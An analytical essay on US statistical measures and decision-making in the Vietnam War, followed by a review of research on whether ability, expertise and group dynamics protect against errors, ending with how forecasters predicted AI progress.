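In the Second World War, commanders could usually tell from a map whether they were winning. Vietnam had no front lines, and holding ground meant little there, as Daddis (2009) points out in *No Sure Victory*, a dissertation on how the Army measured its progress. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Rusk gave General Westmoreland several goals for the year. These included moving more people into secure areas, reducing the number of safe Viet Cong bases, and attrition, which meant wearing down the enemy's forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come before most of the other goals. Daddis objects to histories in which the Army counted nothing but bodies, and the Honolulu list supports him. But the dead were easier to count than secure villagers, and body counts measured progress toward the goal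 Westmoreland cared about most.

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground and their officers radioed the number of dead to headquarters, which passed it up to Saigon. Their instructions were to count men of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried arms, so a farmer killed by a shell could easily be reported as a guerrilla. The searchers were often tired and afraid of an ambush. The communists carried away many of their dead, officers guessed how many the artillery had killed, and two units sometimes counted the same bodies.

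Officers had strong reasons to guess high when they reported enemy dead. Many led a battalion for only about six months, and their superiors compared units by the number of enemy they killed. The 9th Infantry Division, whose commander pressed hard for high counts, claimed almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons in one operation in the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969. Many of the dead were probably civilians. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 61 percent of those who replied said the body count was often inflated.

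Even an honest body count did not measure the Viet Cong's political strength. In Operation Attleboro, in autumn 1966, American units fought a Viet Cong division northwest of Saigon. On November 6 they reported 170 enemy casualties for one American killed and 23 wounded. By the end of the month they had dropped 12,000 tons of bombs, and General William DePuy, who ran most of the operation, was very pleased with the results. As Daddis explains, much of the Viet Cong's strength came from its political organization in the villages, which the Americans overlooked while they hunted for military units. DePuy could not tell from the number of dead whether that organization had survived, or how many new recruits the bombing had brought it.

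Inflated counts of enemy dead may have mattered less over the whole war than these stories suggest, since Moïse finds the American total roughly compatible with the figures Hanoi gives now. He also says the daily figure for American dead that reached Johnson was often too low, because it included only deaths reported in time. Johnson probably didn't know that.

### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System was an attempt to measure conditions in South Vietnam's hamlets, which the body count did not cover. The CIA designed it at McNamara's request, and it began in January 1967. Every month the American adviser in each district used a worksheet to grade each hamlet from A to E on 18 points. Half concerned security, such as guerrilla attacks and the Viet Cong's political activity, and half concerned development, such as schools, health care and local government. A computer in Saigon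 averaged the grades. Officials counted the people of any hamlet with an average of A, B or C as relatively secure.

South Vietnam had more than 12,000 hamlets in roughly 240 districts, so an adviser graded about 50 and could not visit most of them in a month. He rarely spoke much Vietnamese and relied heavily on the district chief, who wanted to look successful. The adviser was also grading his own work, because his job was to help the chief make the hamlets safer.

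Averaging the grades could also hide poor security. A hamlet with a D on all nine security points and a B on all nine development points would average a C, and its people would count as relatively secure. A quiet hamlet was hard to interpret because its people might support the government, be too frightened to resist the Viet Cong, or live somewhere the Viet Cong had no reason to attack that month.

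In late 1967 officials announced that 67 percent of South Vietnamese lived in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later communist troops gathered around the cities for the Tet offensive, and very few people in the countryside warned the government. After Tet the figure fell to about 60 percent, so advisers did report bad news when it was obvious. The ratings were probably more useful for tracking changes than for learning which side a village supported.

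### The arithmetic of attrition

Attrition could work only if the communists lost men faster than they replaced them, a threshold Westmoreland called the crossover point. In April 1967 he told Johnson that they had apparently reached it the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. His command claimed about 88,000 enemy killed that year. But American intelligence estimated that about 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached draft age each year, about 120,000 of them fit to serve. The Viet Cong recruited more men in the South.

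In 1967, when Westmoreland was asking for up to 200,000 more men, Alain Enthoven, the economist who headed McNamara's Systems Analysis office, assessed what they could achieve in a memorandum of May 4, which is in the Pentagon Papers. His figures implied that the communists could replace about 3,300 losses a week, or about 172,000 a year. If the extra Americans came and the unusually good results of early 1967 continued, the communists might lose 3,700 men a week. Their forces would then shrink by 400 a week, and Enthoven reckoned that destroying them would take ten years. If results fell back to the 1966 average, the communists would lose only 2,100 men a week, which they could easily replace.

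Both estimates assumed that more American troops would produce more fighting, but the enemy had a good deal of control over how much fighting took place. The same month, Enthoven's staff circulated a study of 56 firefights from 1966, later reprinted in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975). In 47 of the 56, the communists had knowingly stood and fought, and in 44, or 79 percent, they had surprised the Americans. A separate Army study found that the communists started 88 percent of fights.

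The analysts also read the commanders' reports on 77 operations, which claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. They could trace how the losses had happened in only 3,600 cases. In 1,982 of those cases, or 55 percent, the enemy had sought the fight.

The table combines that 55 percent with Enthoven's weekly figures. It is a rough illustration, because the 55 percent comes from 1966 and the last row assumes that the communists lost about the same number of men in each of those fights.

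| Assumption, with 200,000 more American troops | Enemy losses per week | Losses the enemy could replace per week | Possible weekly change in enemy strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results like the 1966 average | 2,100 | 3,300 | +1,200 |
| Results like early 1967 | 3,700 | 3,300 | −400 |
| Results like early 1967, but the enemy avoids half the fights it would have started | 2,700 | 3,300 | +600 |

The communist forces could have stopped shrinking by avoiding only about a fifth of those fights. The strategy therefore depended on the enemy continuing to seek battles that were destroying him. Thayer's collection shows that the analysts recognized this in 1967, when they wrote that if the enemy's losses became unacceptable, he could turn to mortar attacks, small guerrilla actions or terrorism.

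In 1968 the communists attacked the cities instead, and the American command claimed 181,000 killed, more than Enthoven's limit for a whole year, but the war went on. This was partly because the claim was inflated. But in September Enthoven's office estimated that the communists could continue for at least three more years even at the loss rates of the first half of 1968. The communists had also cut their losses sharply in July, although allied operations continued at a very high level. No one could calculate how many deaths would make Hanoi give up, so passing the crossover point would not by itself have won the war.

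The September study also compared monthly figures since January 1966. Enemy attacks accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths, while the number of large allied operations made almost no difference. The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an operation counted once whether it led to one fight or a dozen. This is a good objection, and the analysts themselves had called the statistics tentative. The Army also argued that an enemy who used his freedom mainly to avoid combat didn't have the initiative. That would be right in a conventional war, but in Vietnam the communists only had to outlast the Americans.

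### What the analysts told the government

Enthoven's office, which found the flaw in attrition, had little part in running the war. Enthoven and his aide K. Wayne Smith wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that no one had "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war." In *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of their book for Time, Lawrence Barrett wrote that the Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies Enthoven offered them. Enthoven told the Johnson Library in a 1968 interview, *Oral History Transcript*, that the department's disappointments had usually come from "not enough analysis rather than too much." He spent most of his time on the forces and weapons the country would need years later, and said that analysis hardly entered into military operations. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an American Heritage interview from the 1980s, he said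 that Westmoreland didn't think he needed a scientific analysis of which operations worked.

Enthoven's best example of his method came from missile defense rather than Vietnam. The Army wanted to defend American cities against Soviet missiles, and it calculated the benefits from official forecasts of what the Soviet Union would build. But the forecasters had assumed that the United States would have no such defense. McNamara himself saw that this mattered. Once the analysts allowed for a Soviet response, such as decoys and multiple warheads, the defense no longer looked effective. The planners of the attrition strategy in Vietnam made much the same mistake by assuming that the enemy would keep fighting in the same way. McNamara's methods could expose that mistake, and he had caught it in the missile defense analysis.

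Enthoven had an obvious interest in defending his methods. When an interviewer asked whether analysis had ever led the department astray, he said no. But in the same interview he admitted telling a Senate committee that big errors in the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. Shortly afterward, many weapons turned out to cost far more than he had projected. The surviving studies support him on Vietnam, but they came late. His office began its regular reports on the war in January 1967, when almost 400,000 Americans were already there.

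CIA analysts had been pessimistic for much longer, and they used simpler methods. *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam*, an account by Ford, a former senior CIA officer, explains that they had no secret sources of their own and no special technique. Many had worked on Indochina for years and remembered how false optimism had contributed to the French defeat. They were also under less pressure than military intelligence officers to support the policy. In 1964 and 1965 they warned repeatedly that a larger American war would not save South Vietnam without political progress in Saigon and the villages.

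The CIA's analysts sometimes gave in to pressure. Early in 1963 they helped draft an estimate that described poor leadership, low morale and communist infiltration in the South Vietnamese army. The military, the embassy and the CIA's own director, John McCone, objected, and the revised estimate opened with the claim that communist progress "has been blunted." Less than four weeks later, riots began in Hue that eventually led to Diem's death.

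In mid-1964 the White House asked the CIA's estimators what they thought of the domino theory. They did not expect the rest of the Far East to turn communist in rapid succession if South Vietnam and Laos did. Ford says their answer had no effect on policymakers. It should have influenced them more than any forecast about the fighting, because it concerned the harm of leaving, which officials examined least. But the estimators also warned that losing South Vietnam would badly damage the American position in Asia, largely because Washington had promised so publicly to save it.

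Officials also had a warning from war games. In April and September 1964 the Joint Chiefs' staff ran two exercises called SIGMA, in which officials and officers played the governments in Washington and Hanoi. McGeorge Bundy and McNaughton took part in the September game. Both times the Hanoi team responded to American bombing by sending more men south, and the Washington team faced the prospect of a much larger war. Bundy and McNaughton still recommended bombing a few months later. The games could not prove how Hanoi would respond, since Americans were guessing what the North Vietnamese would do, but they guessed well.

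In the summer of 1966 nearly fifty scientists studied the bombing under JASON, a group that advised the Pentagon. They concluded that it had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy, its weapons came from China and the Soviet Union, and the forces in the South needed few supplies. This study did influence McNamara, who recommended that October that the bombing level off. The scientists had also proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors to stop infiltration, which he quickly took up, but it never worked as he hoped. He may have found it easier to accept that the bombing had failed because the same scientists offered him another technical solution.

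### Why the warnings changed so little

*The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post* (Reinstein, 2018) argues that Kennedy and Johnson used intelligence to confirm their belief that losing South Vietnam was unthinkable. The title comes from Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau and compared policymakers who consult intelligence to a drunk who uses a lamp post for support, not light. Both presidents made important decisions in small, informal meetings, so it was easy to leave out an analyst who brought bad news. Analysts had reported for years that the bombing was not pushing Hanoi into negotiations. On October 4, 1967, Johnson told his advisers that it must be hurting the North Vietnamese, whatever the reports said, because "I can feel it in my bones," and nobody objected.

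Officials who disregarded intelligence reports were hardly putting their faith in numbers. Reinstein partly blames the analysts, who often wrote vaguely and cited no sources. The reports were also easier to ignore because American intelligence never broke Hanoi's high-level codes or recruited a spy in its government.

Reinstein's argument does not fully fit 1965, when Johnson accepted gloomy views of the fighting and repeated them on the telephone. He was much less willing to hear that the United States could survive a defeat. In September 1967 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, sent Johnson a paper concluding that the risks of an unfavorable outcome were probably "more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated." McNamara later wrote that Johnson had not shown it to him.

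That same year military officials pressed the CIA to accept an estimate of communist forces that it believed was too low. CIA analysts thought these forces were far larger than Westmoreland's command estimated, mainly because the command gave too little weight to part-time village militia. General Abrams, by then Westmoreland's deputy, cabled that a higher total would contradict the image of success the command had presented. The CIA gave way, and the estimate published in November left the militia out of the total. American troops still included dead militia members in the body count, so the command was subtracting their deaths from a total that excluded them.

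Komer (1972), in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, blamed the habits of large organizations. Robert Komer had worked on the war from 1966 to 1968, first at the White House and then as head of the pacification program in Saigon. He argued that the Army had prepared to fight the Russians in Europe and fought much the same way in Vietnam, because it had little incentive or ability to fight differently. Commanders turned to attrition because they had enormous firepower and couldn't pin down the enemy. Military intelligence concentrated on large enemy units, which it understood best, and neglected the communists' political organization. People left soon after they had learned something, because tours were short. Like Enthoven, Komer found very little systematic analysis of performance. He thought organizations dislike such analysis because it means examining themselves.

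Komer was defending his own program, pacification, which he thought would have worked better than attrition if the government had tried it seriously before 1967. His explanation of the Army's behavior is still persuasive, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been misled by statistics. It is less useful for explaining why the president and his civilian advisers let the Army continue.

The claim that officials did too much analysis is the least convincing explanation. The command counted constantly but rarely asked whether attrition could succeed, and when Enthoven's office did ask, it could answer with fairly simple arithmetic. Bad measurement did do damage in 1966 and 1967. By making enemy deaths a goal, Washington gave officers a reason to exaggerate the count and made it easier to ignore the killing of civilians. McNamara deserves much of the blame, since he helped to set the goal and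 was well known for liking figures.

The best explanation for the largest decisions is that good analysis had some influence, but not enough. Enthoven's memorandum strengthened the case against sending 200,000 more men in 1967, and his staff made a similar case to Clifford after Tet. Analysts could help limit the war, but they couldn't persuade Johnson that losing it was acceptable. Better figures probably wouldn't have changed his mind either. In December 1965, a few weeks after McNamara had recommended sending about 400,000 men, Johnson asked him whether it was true that there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily. "That's right," McNamara said, in an exchange that Daddis quotes. "We have been too optimistic."

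## Does ability make people or teams more prone to this kind of failure?

Neither good analysis nor George Ball's dissent persuaded Johnson to accept defeat in 1965. Less gifted advisers might have done no better, or they might have been more cautious. Vietnam alone can't settle this, since people study it because it went wrong. Clever people hold many of the important jobs, so a study of disasters alone would find plenty of them even if ability didn't make failure more likely.

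The argument about brilliance mixes three claims that need different evidence. Ability might cause the error, for example by making people too sure of their own judgment. It might fail to prevent an error that anyone could make. Or it might make an ordinary error more harmful by putting the people who make it in powerful positions. Halberstam's thesis is right only if ability causes the error. If ability only fails to prevent it, a president should still hire the ablest people he can find, but shouldn't count on their ability to prevent it.

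### Eisenhower in 1954

By the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near Laos, and France wanted American air strikes. Eisenhower already doubted that force would work. *Eisenhower for Our Time* quotes his March 1951 diary, where he was convinced that "no military victory is possible in that kind of theater." In January 1954 he told the National Security Council that a war in Indochina would absorb American troops "by divisions." But he wavered at the same meeting when Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested that one squadron might save the garrison in an afternoon. Eisenhower mused about giving some adventurous pilots planes without insignia.

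On March 31 Radford asked the service chiefs whether to recommend air support. General Matthew Ridgway's answer was an "emphatic and immediate" no, as he recorded in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)*. Six days later the National Security Council discussed a staff paper on several ways to intervene. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records that the intelligence chiefs agreed an American force large enough to beat the Viet Minh would run a very great risk of bringing China in. They differed only over whether the chance was above or below 50 percent. John Foster Dulles reported that congressional leaders would support intervention only as part of a coalition, and only if France sped up independence for Indochina and kept its own troops in the war. Eisenhower said there was "no possibility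 whatever" of the United States going in alone.

Eisenhower also objected in private to the idea that losing Indochina would necessarily mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia, but the next day he made that argument to reporters, using the image of a row of dominoes. The council had already set up a committee on how to save the rest of the region if Indochina fell. Johnson's advisers rarely gave that problem so much attention.

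On April 29 Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid program, urged the council to send American forces into southern Indochina even if the French gave up and the British refused to help. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 194th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records his long argument with President Eisenhower. Eisenhower said that Asians would see American colonialism replacing French, and that intervening alone would mean a general war with China. Stassen answered that America had to lead. Eisenhower replied that a leader without allies "is just an adventurer like Genghis Khan." Vice President Richard Nixon wanted air strikes with or without the British, and Eisenhower said he would take that proposal to Congress if he could be sure the French would stay and fight. The garrison fell on May 7 without American intervention.

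Eisenhower and his businessmen come out well in the comparison with 1965, but it is better evidence about procedure than about intelligence. Burke and Greenstein asked whether each president's advisers had examined the alternatives systematically, not whether the decisions were wise. Eisenhower had a Planning Board that wrote option papers and a council that argued over them in front of him. Kennedy abolished the board, according to American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council*, because he blamed such paperwork for a timid foreign policy. The journalist Bob Schieffer, in *Advice and dissent; what LBJ could have learned from Ike*, took from Burke and Greenstein's book a warning about presidents with a mania for secrecy. Halberstam could reply that confident people are the most likely to think they don't need procedure. That is plausible, but the presidents' backgrounds may also have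 mattered, since Kennedy came from Congress, where members run their offices informally, and Eisenhower had spent his career in the army.

Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower chose to stay out. The journalist Chalmers Roberts thought Congress had stopped him, and some later historians thought he set conditions he knew nobody could meet. Others think, as *Eisenhower for Our Time* argues, that he would have gone in under the right conditions. This last view fits the April 29 meeting best. Eisenhower also had an easier choice than Johnson, because the armistice in Korea was less than a year old, the French were doing the fighting, and the United States had made no promise of its own to a government in Saigon, though Eisenhower soon made one. *Eisenhower and Vietnam* argues that throughout his presidency American leaders exaggerated Vietnam's strategic importance because they saw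 it in terms of containment.

The two decisions differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the advisers' ability. The comparison does show that a president who expected a war to go badly could refuse to enter it, even when senior men urged him to. Eisenhower may have found refusing easier because few people would accuse the general who commanded the invasion of Normandy of being soft.

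### The missile crisis of 1962

The missile crisis is a better test in one respect, because it involved most of the same men. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy gathered advisers including McNamara, Bundy, Rusk, Taylor and Ball, and Johnson attended many of the meetings. On the first day they talked mainly about air strikes. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and at the end of the month Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

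The historian Brian VanDeMark describes the Cuban missile crisis in *Road to Disaster* (2018), a book about how the same officials later went wrong in Vietnam. According to the summary of his account in The Spectator's *The disaster of Vietnam and the men who can’t get over it*, tempers cooled after the missiles were discovered, and Kennedy listened to people who knew how the Soviets thought. One was Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow who had known Khrushchev personally. Nobody in the Cabinet Room in July 1965 knew Ho Chi Minh's government nearly as well. This contrast is good evidence for the part of Halberstam's argument that concerns ignorance.

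Vietnam is much weaker evidence that brilliance makes this kind of failure more likely. Many of these officials had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, which failed within three days. They then handled the missile crisis well and went on to escalate in Vietnam. They were about as clever each time, so cleverness can't explain why the results differed, though it might have contributed to the failures in combination with something else. Bundy's approach as an adviser also varied. The National Interest's *The President's Man*, a review of Andrew Preston's study of him, notes that in many policy debates he leaned against the prevailing advice so that the president remained free to decide. On Vietnam, he reinforced the prevailing advice.

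The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was also a less clear success for the group than it seems. Kennedy's secret recordings show that on October 27 he was more willing than most of his advisers to trade away the American missiles in Turkey. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, which McNamara learned only in 1992. If Kennedy had followed the advice to strike and invade, it might have led to nuclear war. Mark Moyar argues that the peaceful outcome gave McNamara too much faith in small, measured uses of force. If he is right, the harm came from earlier success, which can mislead people of any ability.

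### Blindness to one's own bias

Psychologists can compare large numbers of people who differ in ability, which historians of a single government can't. The best-known result seems at first to support Halberstam. In a 2012 study, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave 482 undergraduates short descriptions of common errors in reasoning, such as judging a decision by its outcome. The students rated how prone they were to each error and how prone the average student was. Most thought they were less biased than others, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. The pattern was somewhat stronger among students with higher college admission scores.

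A *New Yorker* article soon turned this into the claim that smart people are more biased. A LessWrong forum post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out that West and his coauthors had written nearly the reverse. Most biases are less common among more able people, and the blind spot was unusual because it did not shrink as ability rose.

In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested ability directly instead of relying on self-reported scores, in two online experiments with 653 and 404 adults from Canada and the United States. In both, abler people tended to have a larger blind spot. The correlation was 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. An earlier study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues had found no such relationship. The second experiment also measured how prone people were to six biases. Abler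 people were less prone to three of them and about equally prone to the other three, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

One item in the first experiment was escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course because one chose it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their own tendency at 4.06 and the average respondent's at 4.80. They can't all have been right, but part of the gap may come from the way psychologists ask. Researchers first tell people that a bias is common, which suggests that the average person has it, but give them no information about themselves before asking them to rate both. Mandel and colleagues found this explanation more convincing than the alternatives they tested, and they doubt that the blind spot is wholly a failure of self-knowledge. The research therefore gives only slight support to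 the idea that McNamara's ability hid his faults from him, since a man who thinks he reasons better than the average official may be correct.

### Numbers and politics

More worryingly, clever people may be better at defending what they already want to believe. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with 1,111 American adults. Each person saw a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 percent of them improved, against 75 percent of those who used it. But the cream looks effective if you notice only the 223 users who got better.

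Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down. People with strong number skills usually did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, people at every skill level did better when the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points for partisans with weak number skills and about 45 points for those with strong skills. Kahan proposed that numerate people stopped at the easy answer when it pleased them and did the arithmetic when it didn't.

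This would be a case of ability making an error worse, but later studies have not supported it well. Therese Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar table about refugees and crime. They found plenty of political bias, but less among people with better number skills. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand published *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. Political bias in reading data seems to be real, and number skills do not reliably remove it, but it is much less likely that they generally make it worse.

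### Experts who forecast

None of these experiments involved anyone with expert knowledge of the subject. From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did far better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Having a doctorate or long experience made little difference to their accuracy.

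Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than how much they knew. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many smaller ones. Hedgehogs applied a single theory to everything, and they were less accurate and more overconfident than foxes. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit. Walt Rostow, with his theory of the stages of growth, was close to a pure hedgehog. Knowledge did seem to make people like him worse forecasters, but it wasn't enough on its own, since foxes were also knowledgeable.

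Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the tournament as proof that keeping score can identify people who forecast much better than the usual baselines. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers made about 199 events over two years. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2. Political knowledge and open-mindedness also helped. People who frequently revised their forecasts did even better.

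The project also put its best 2 percent, the superforecasters, into teams together. These teams became more accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if gathering the brightest people in one room bred arrogance. But they worked under very favorable conditions. Every forecast was scored, unlike Bundy's odds for the bombing, and the questions usually had answers within months. No superforecaster had to defend a policy of his own or feared losing an election.

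### Putting more into a failure

Someone who has chosen a policy has a reason to keep believing in it. In 1976 the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment on this, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, whose title echoed an antiwar song about Vietnam. He asked 240 business students to play an executive giving research money to one of two divisions of a company. Half chose the division themselves, and the other half read that an earlier executive had chosen it. Some were then told that the division had since done well, others that it had done badly, and all of them divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount given to the previously chosen division, in millions of dollars.

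| Who made the first choice | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| An earlier executive | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The students gave much more to a failing division if they had picked it. Later experiments have not always reproduced the result, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues supported the role of personal responsibility.

Ability seems to offer little protection against this kind of failure. In 2008, Stanovich and West compared students of higher and lower cognitive ability on a range of biases. The tendencies to honor sunk costs (to continue because of what one has already spent) and to favor one's own side of an argument were among those that hardly varied with ability, and the abler students were no more prone to them than the others. These are two of the errors that historians most often see in Johnson's advisers.

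VanDeMark bases his explanation of the war on research of this kind. He told Gurley (2018) that hubris and ignorance were part of the story but that "it goes deeper than that." In his view, officials under pressure relied on rules of thumb, noticed what confirmed their beliefs and committed more to justify what they had already invested. *How A Failure Of Decision-Making Put The US On A Road*, an extract from his book in Task & Purpose, describes overloaded officials who had to deal with Europe, China, India and the Middle East on the same day as Vietnam, and who made small reactive decisions when large ones were needed. All people do these things, so in his account the officials' brilliance did not cause the disaster, though it failed to prevent it.

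The book's reviewers liked the history better than the psychology. Washington Independent Review of Books' *Road to Disaster* called the book a landmark, while Splice Today's *Misguided Beliefs* called the history strong but the cognitive science shallow. Publishers Weekly's *Road to Disaster* found that sunk costs clearly applied but that some other ideas, such as the tendency to overvalue things one has helped to make, did not. The Spectator's reviewer objected, more seriously, that VanDeMark assumes nobody could have won the war, so he treats every step into it as an error and then finds a bias to explain it. But a bias is a fault in reasoning, and a carefully reasoned decision can also turn out badly. VanDeMark also helped McNamara and Clark Clifford with their memoirs, and he may be inclined to attribute decisions to human weakness when others would find the policymakers guilty.

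Sunk costs explain the war in 1966 and 1967 better than in early 1965. In February 1965 the United States had lost a few hundred men in Vietnam. McNamara and Bundy had supported the commitment there since 1961, as Staw's theory would require, but Johnson had inherited it. In 1966 and 1967 Johnson was adding to an army he had sent himself. McNamara fits the theory poorly even then. He was as responsible for the war as anyone except the president, yet he was among the first of its managers to lose faith in it.

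VanDeMark's remedies include outside experts on countries that are not yet in crisis, and a checklist that makes officials question their assumptions before they act. He cites hospitals where deaths fell by 47 percent after they adopted a surgical checklist. A much larger 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths. Surgeons at least know which steps belong on the list. The question missing in 1965 was how much harm a defeat would do, and Johnson did ask that more than once. His advisers answered from habit, so outside experts would probably have helped more than a checklist.

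### Able people in groups

Irving Janis thought groupthink arose from the group itself, and that friendly, loyal groups were most at risk. Experimenters have tried since the 1970s to produce groupthink in the laboratory, usually by giving students a problem to discuss under different kinds of leader. Matie Flowers (1977) compared leaders who stated their own view early with leaders who encouraged discussion. Groups under the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts available to them, but the group's cohesion made no difference. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that directive leaders narrowed the discussion, but in her experiment members of the less cohesive groups kept more information to themselves. Won-Woo Park (2000) tested most of Janis's model at once and found support for few of the links Janis had proposed.

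These results support Janis's advice that leaders should hide their preferences, but they undermine his main idea about loyalty. The experiments used students who had known one another for an hour, though, and they are a poor substitute for men who had worked together through several crises. Even so, the experiments give no reason to think abler groups are more prone to groupthink, and Janis never argued that they were.

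To measure how well groups perform in general, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence only weakly predicted a group's general performance, with a correlation of 0.15. Groups did better when members took turns speaking and were good at reading other people's feelings. Bundy seems to have discouraged such turn-taking at the dinner in Saigon, where he cut off the slower talkers.

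Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) challenged the finding. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking did not help. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported that how members worked together mattered more than how skilled each one was. The two teams disagree about how much able members improve a group, but neither found that they make it worse.

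### What experts expected of AI

AI experts' forecasts offer a recent test of whether specialists at the center of a field overrate what it will achieve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The institute hoped they would come to agree, but they didn't on most risks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

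By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including several about AI. For four AI benchmarks, the table shows the probabilities given to the actual results, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
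| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In an earlier contest, in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they also underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters kept guessing too low.

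Specialists were also surprised in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI might help someone cause an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but a model had apparently already done it.

These people made nearly the opposite of the mistake Halberstam described, since they underestimated what their own field could do. They were still overconfident in another sense, because the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. Steinhardt found that the results fell in "the far right tail" of those ranges. The experts may also have done relatively well on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. On the tournament's climate questions, everyone expected too much progress,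 and the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's fuller report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also found. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts twenty years earlier. Ability and knowledge improve forecasts up to a point, and after that, combining several people's views helps more.

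People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. A good record on benchmark questions is therefore little reason to trust someone's view of the larger danger, whether they are calm or alarmed about it. The next questions will not have answers until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts put the chance of this at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent.

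### Ability and power

On this evidence, ability usually improves people's judgment somewhat, but does little to stop them from being swayed by sunk costs or favoring their own side. The case that ability causes failures like Vietnam now rests mainly on Kahan's disputed experiment and Tetlock's findings about "hedgehogs", experts who interpret events through one big idea.

Able people could still do more harm if they hold more power. Suppose an able team makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of its decisions and an ordinary team in 10 percent. If the able team's decisions affect ten times as many people, it will do five times as much harm on average.

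This argument is weaker for Vietnam than it first appears. The presidency and the Defense Department would have been just as powerful with less able men in charge, as they were under Eisenhower, so the abler team would still have been the better choice. The team's reputation may have added to its influence. Senators who thought McNamara was the most capable manager in the country had less reason to check his figures, and Johnson was in awe of Kennedy's men when he first met them.

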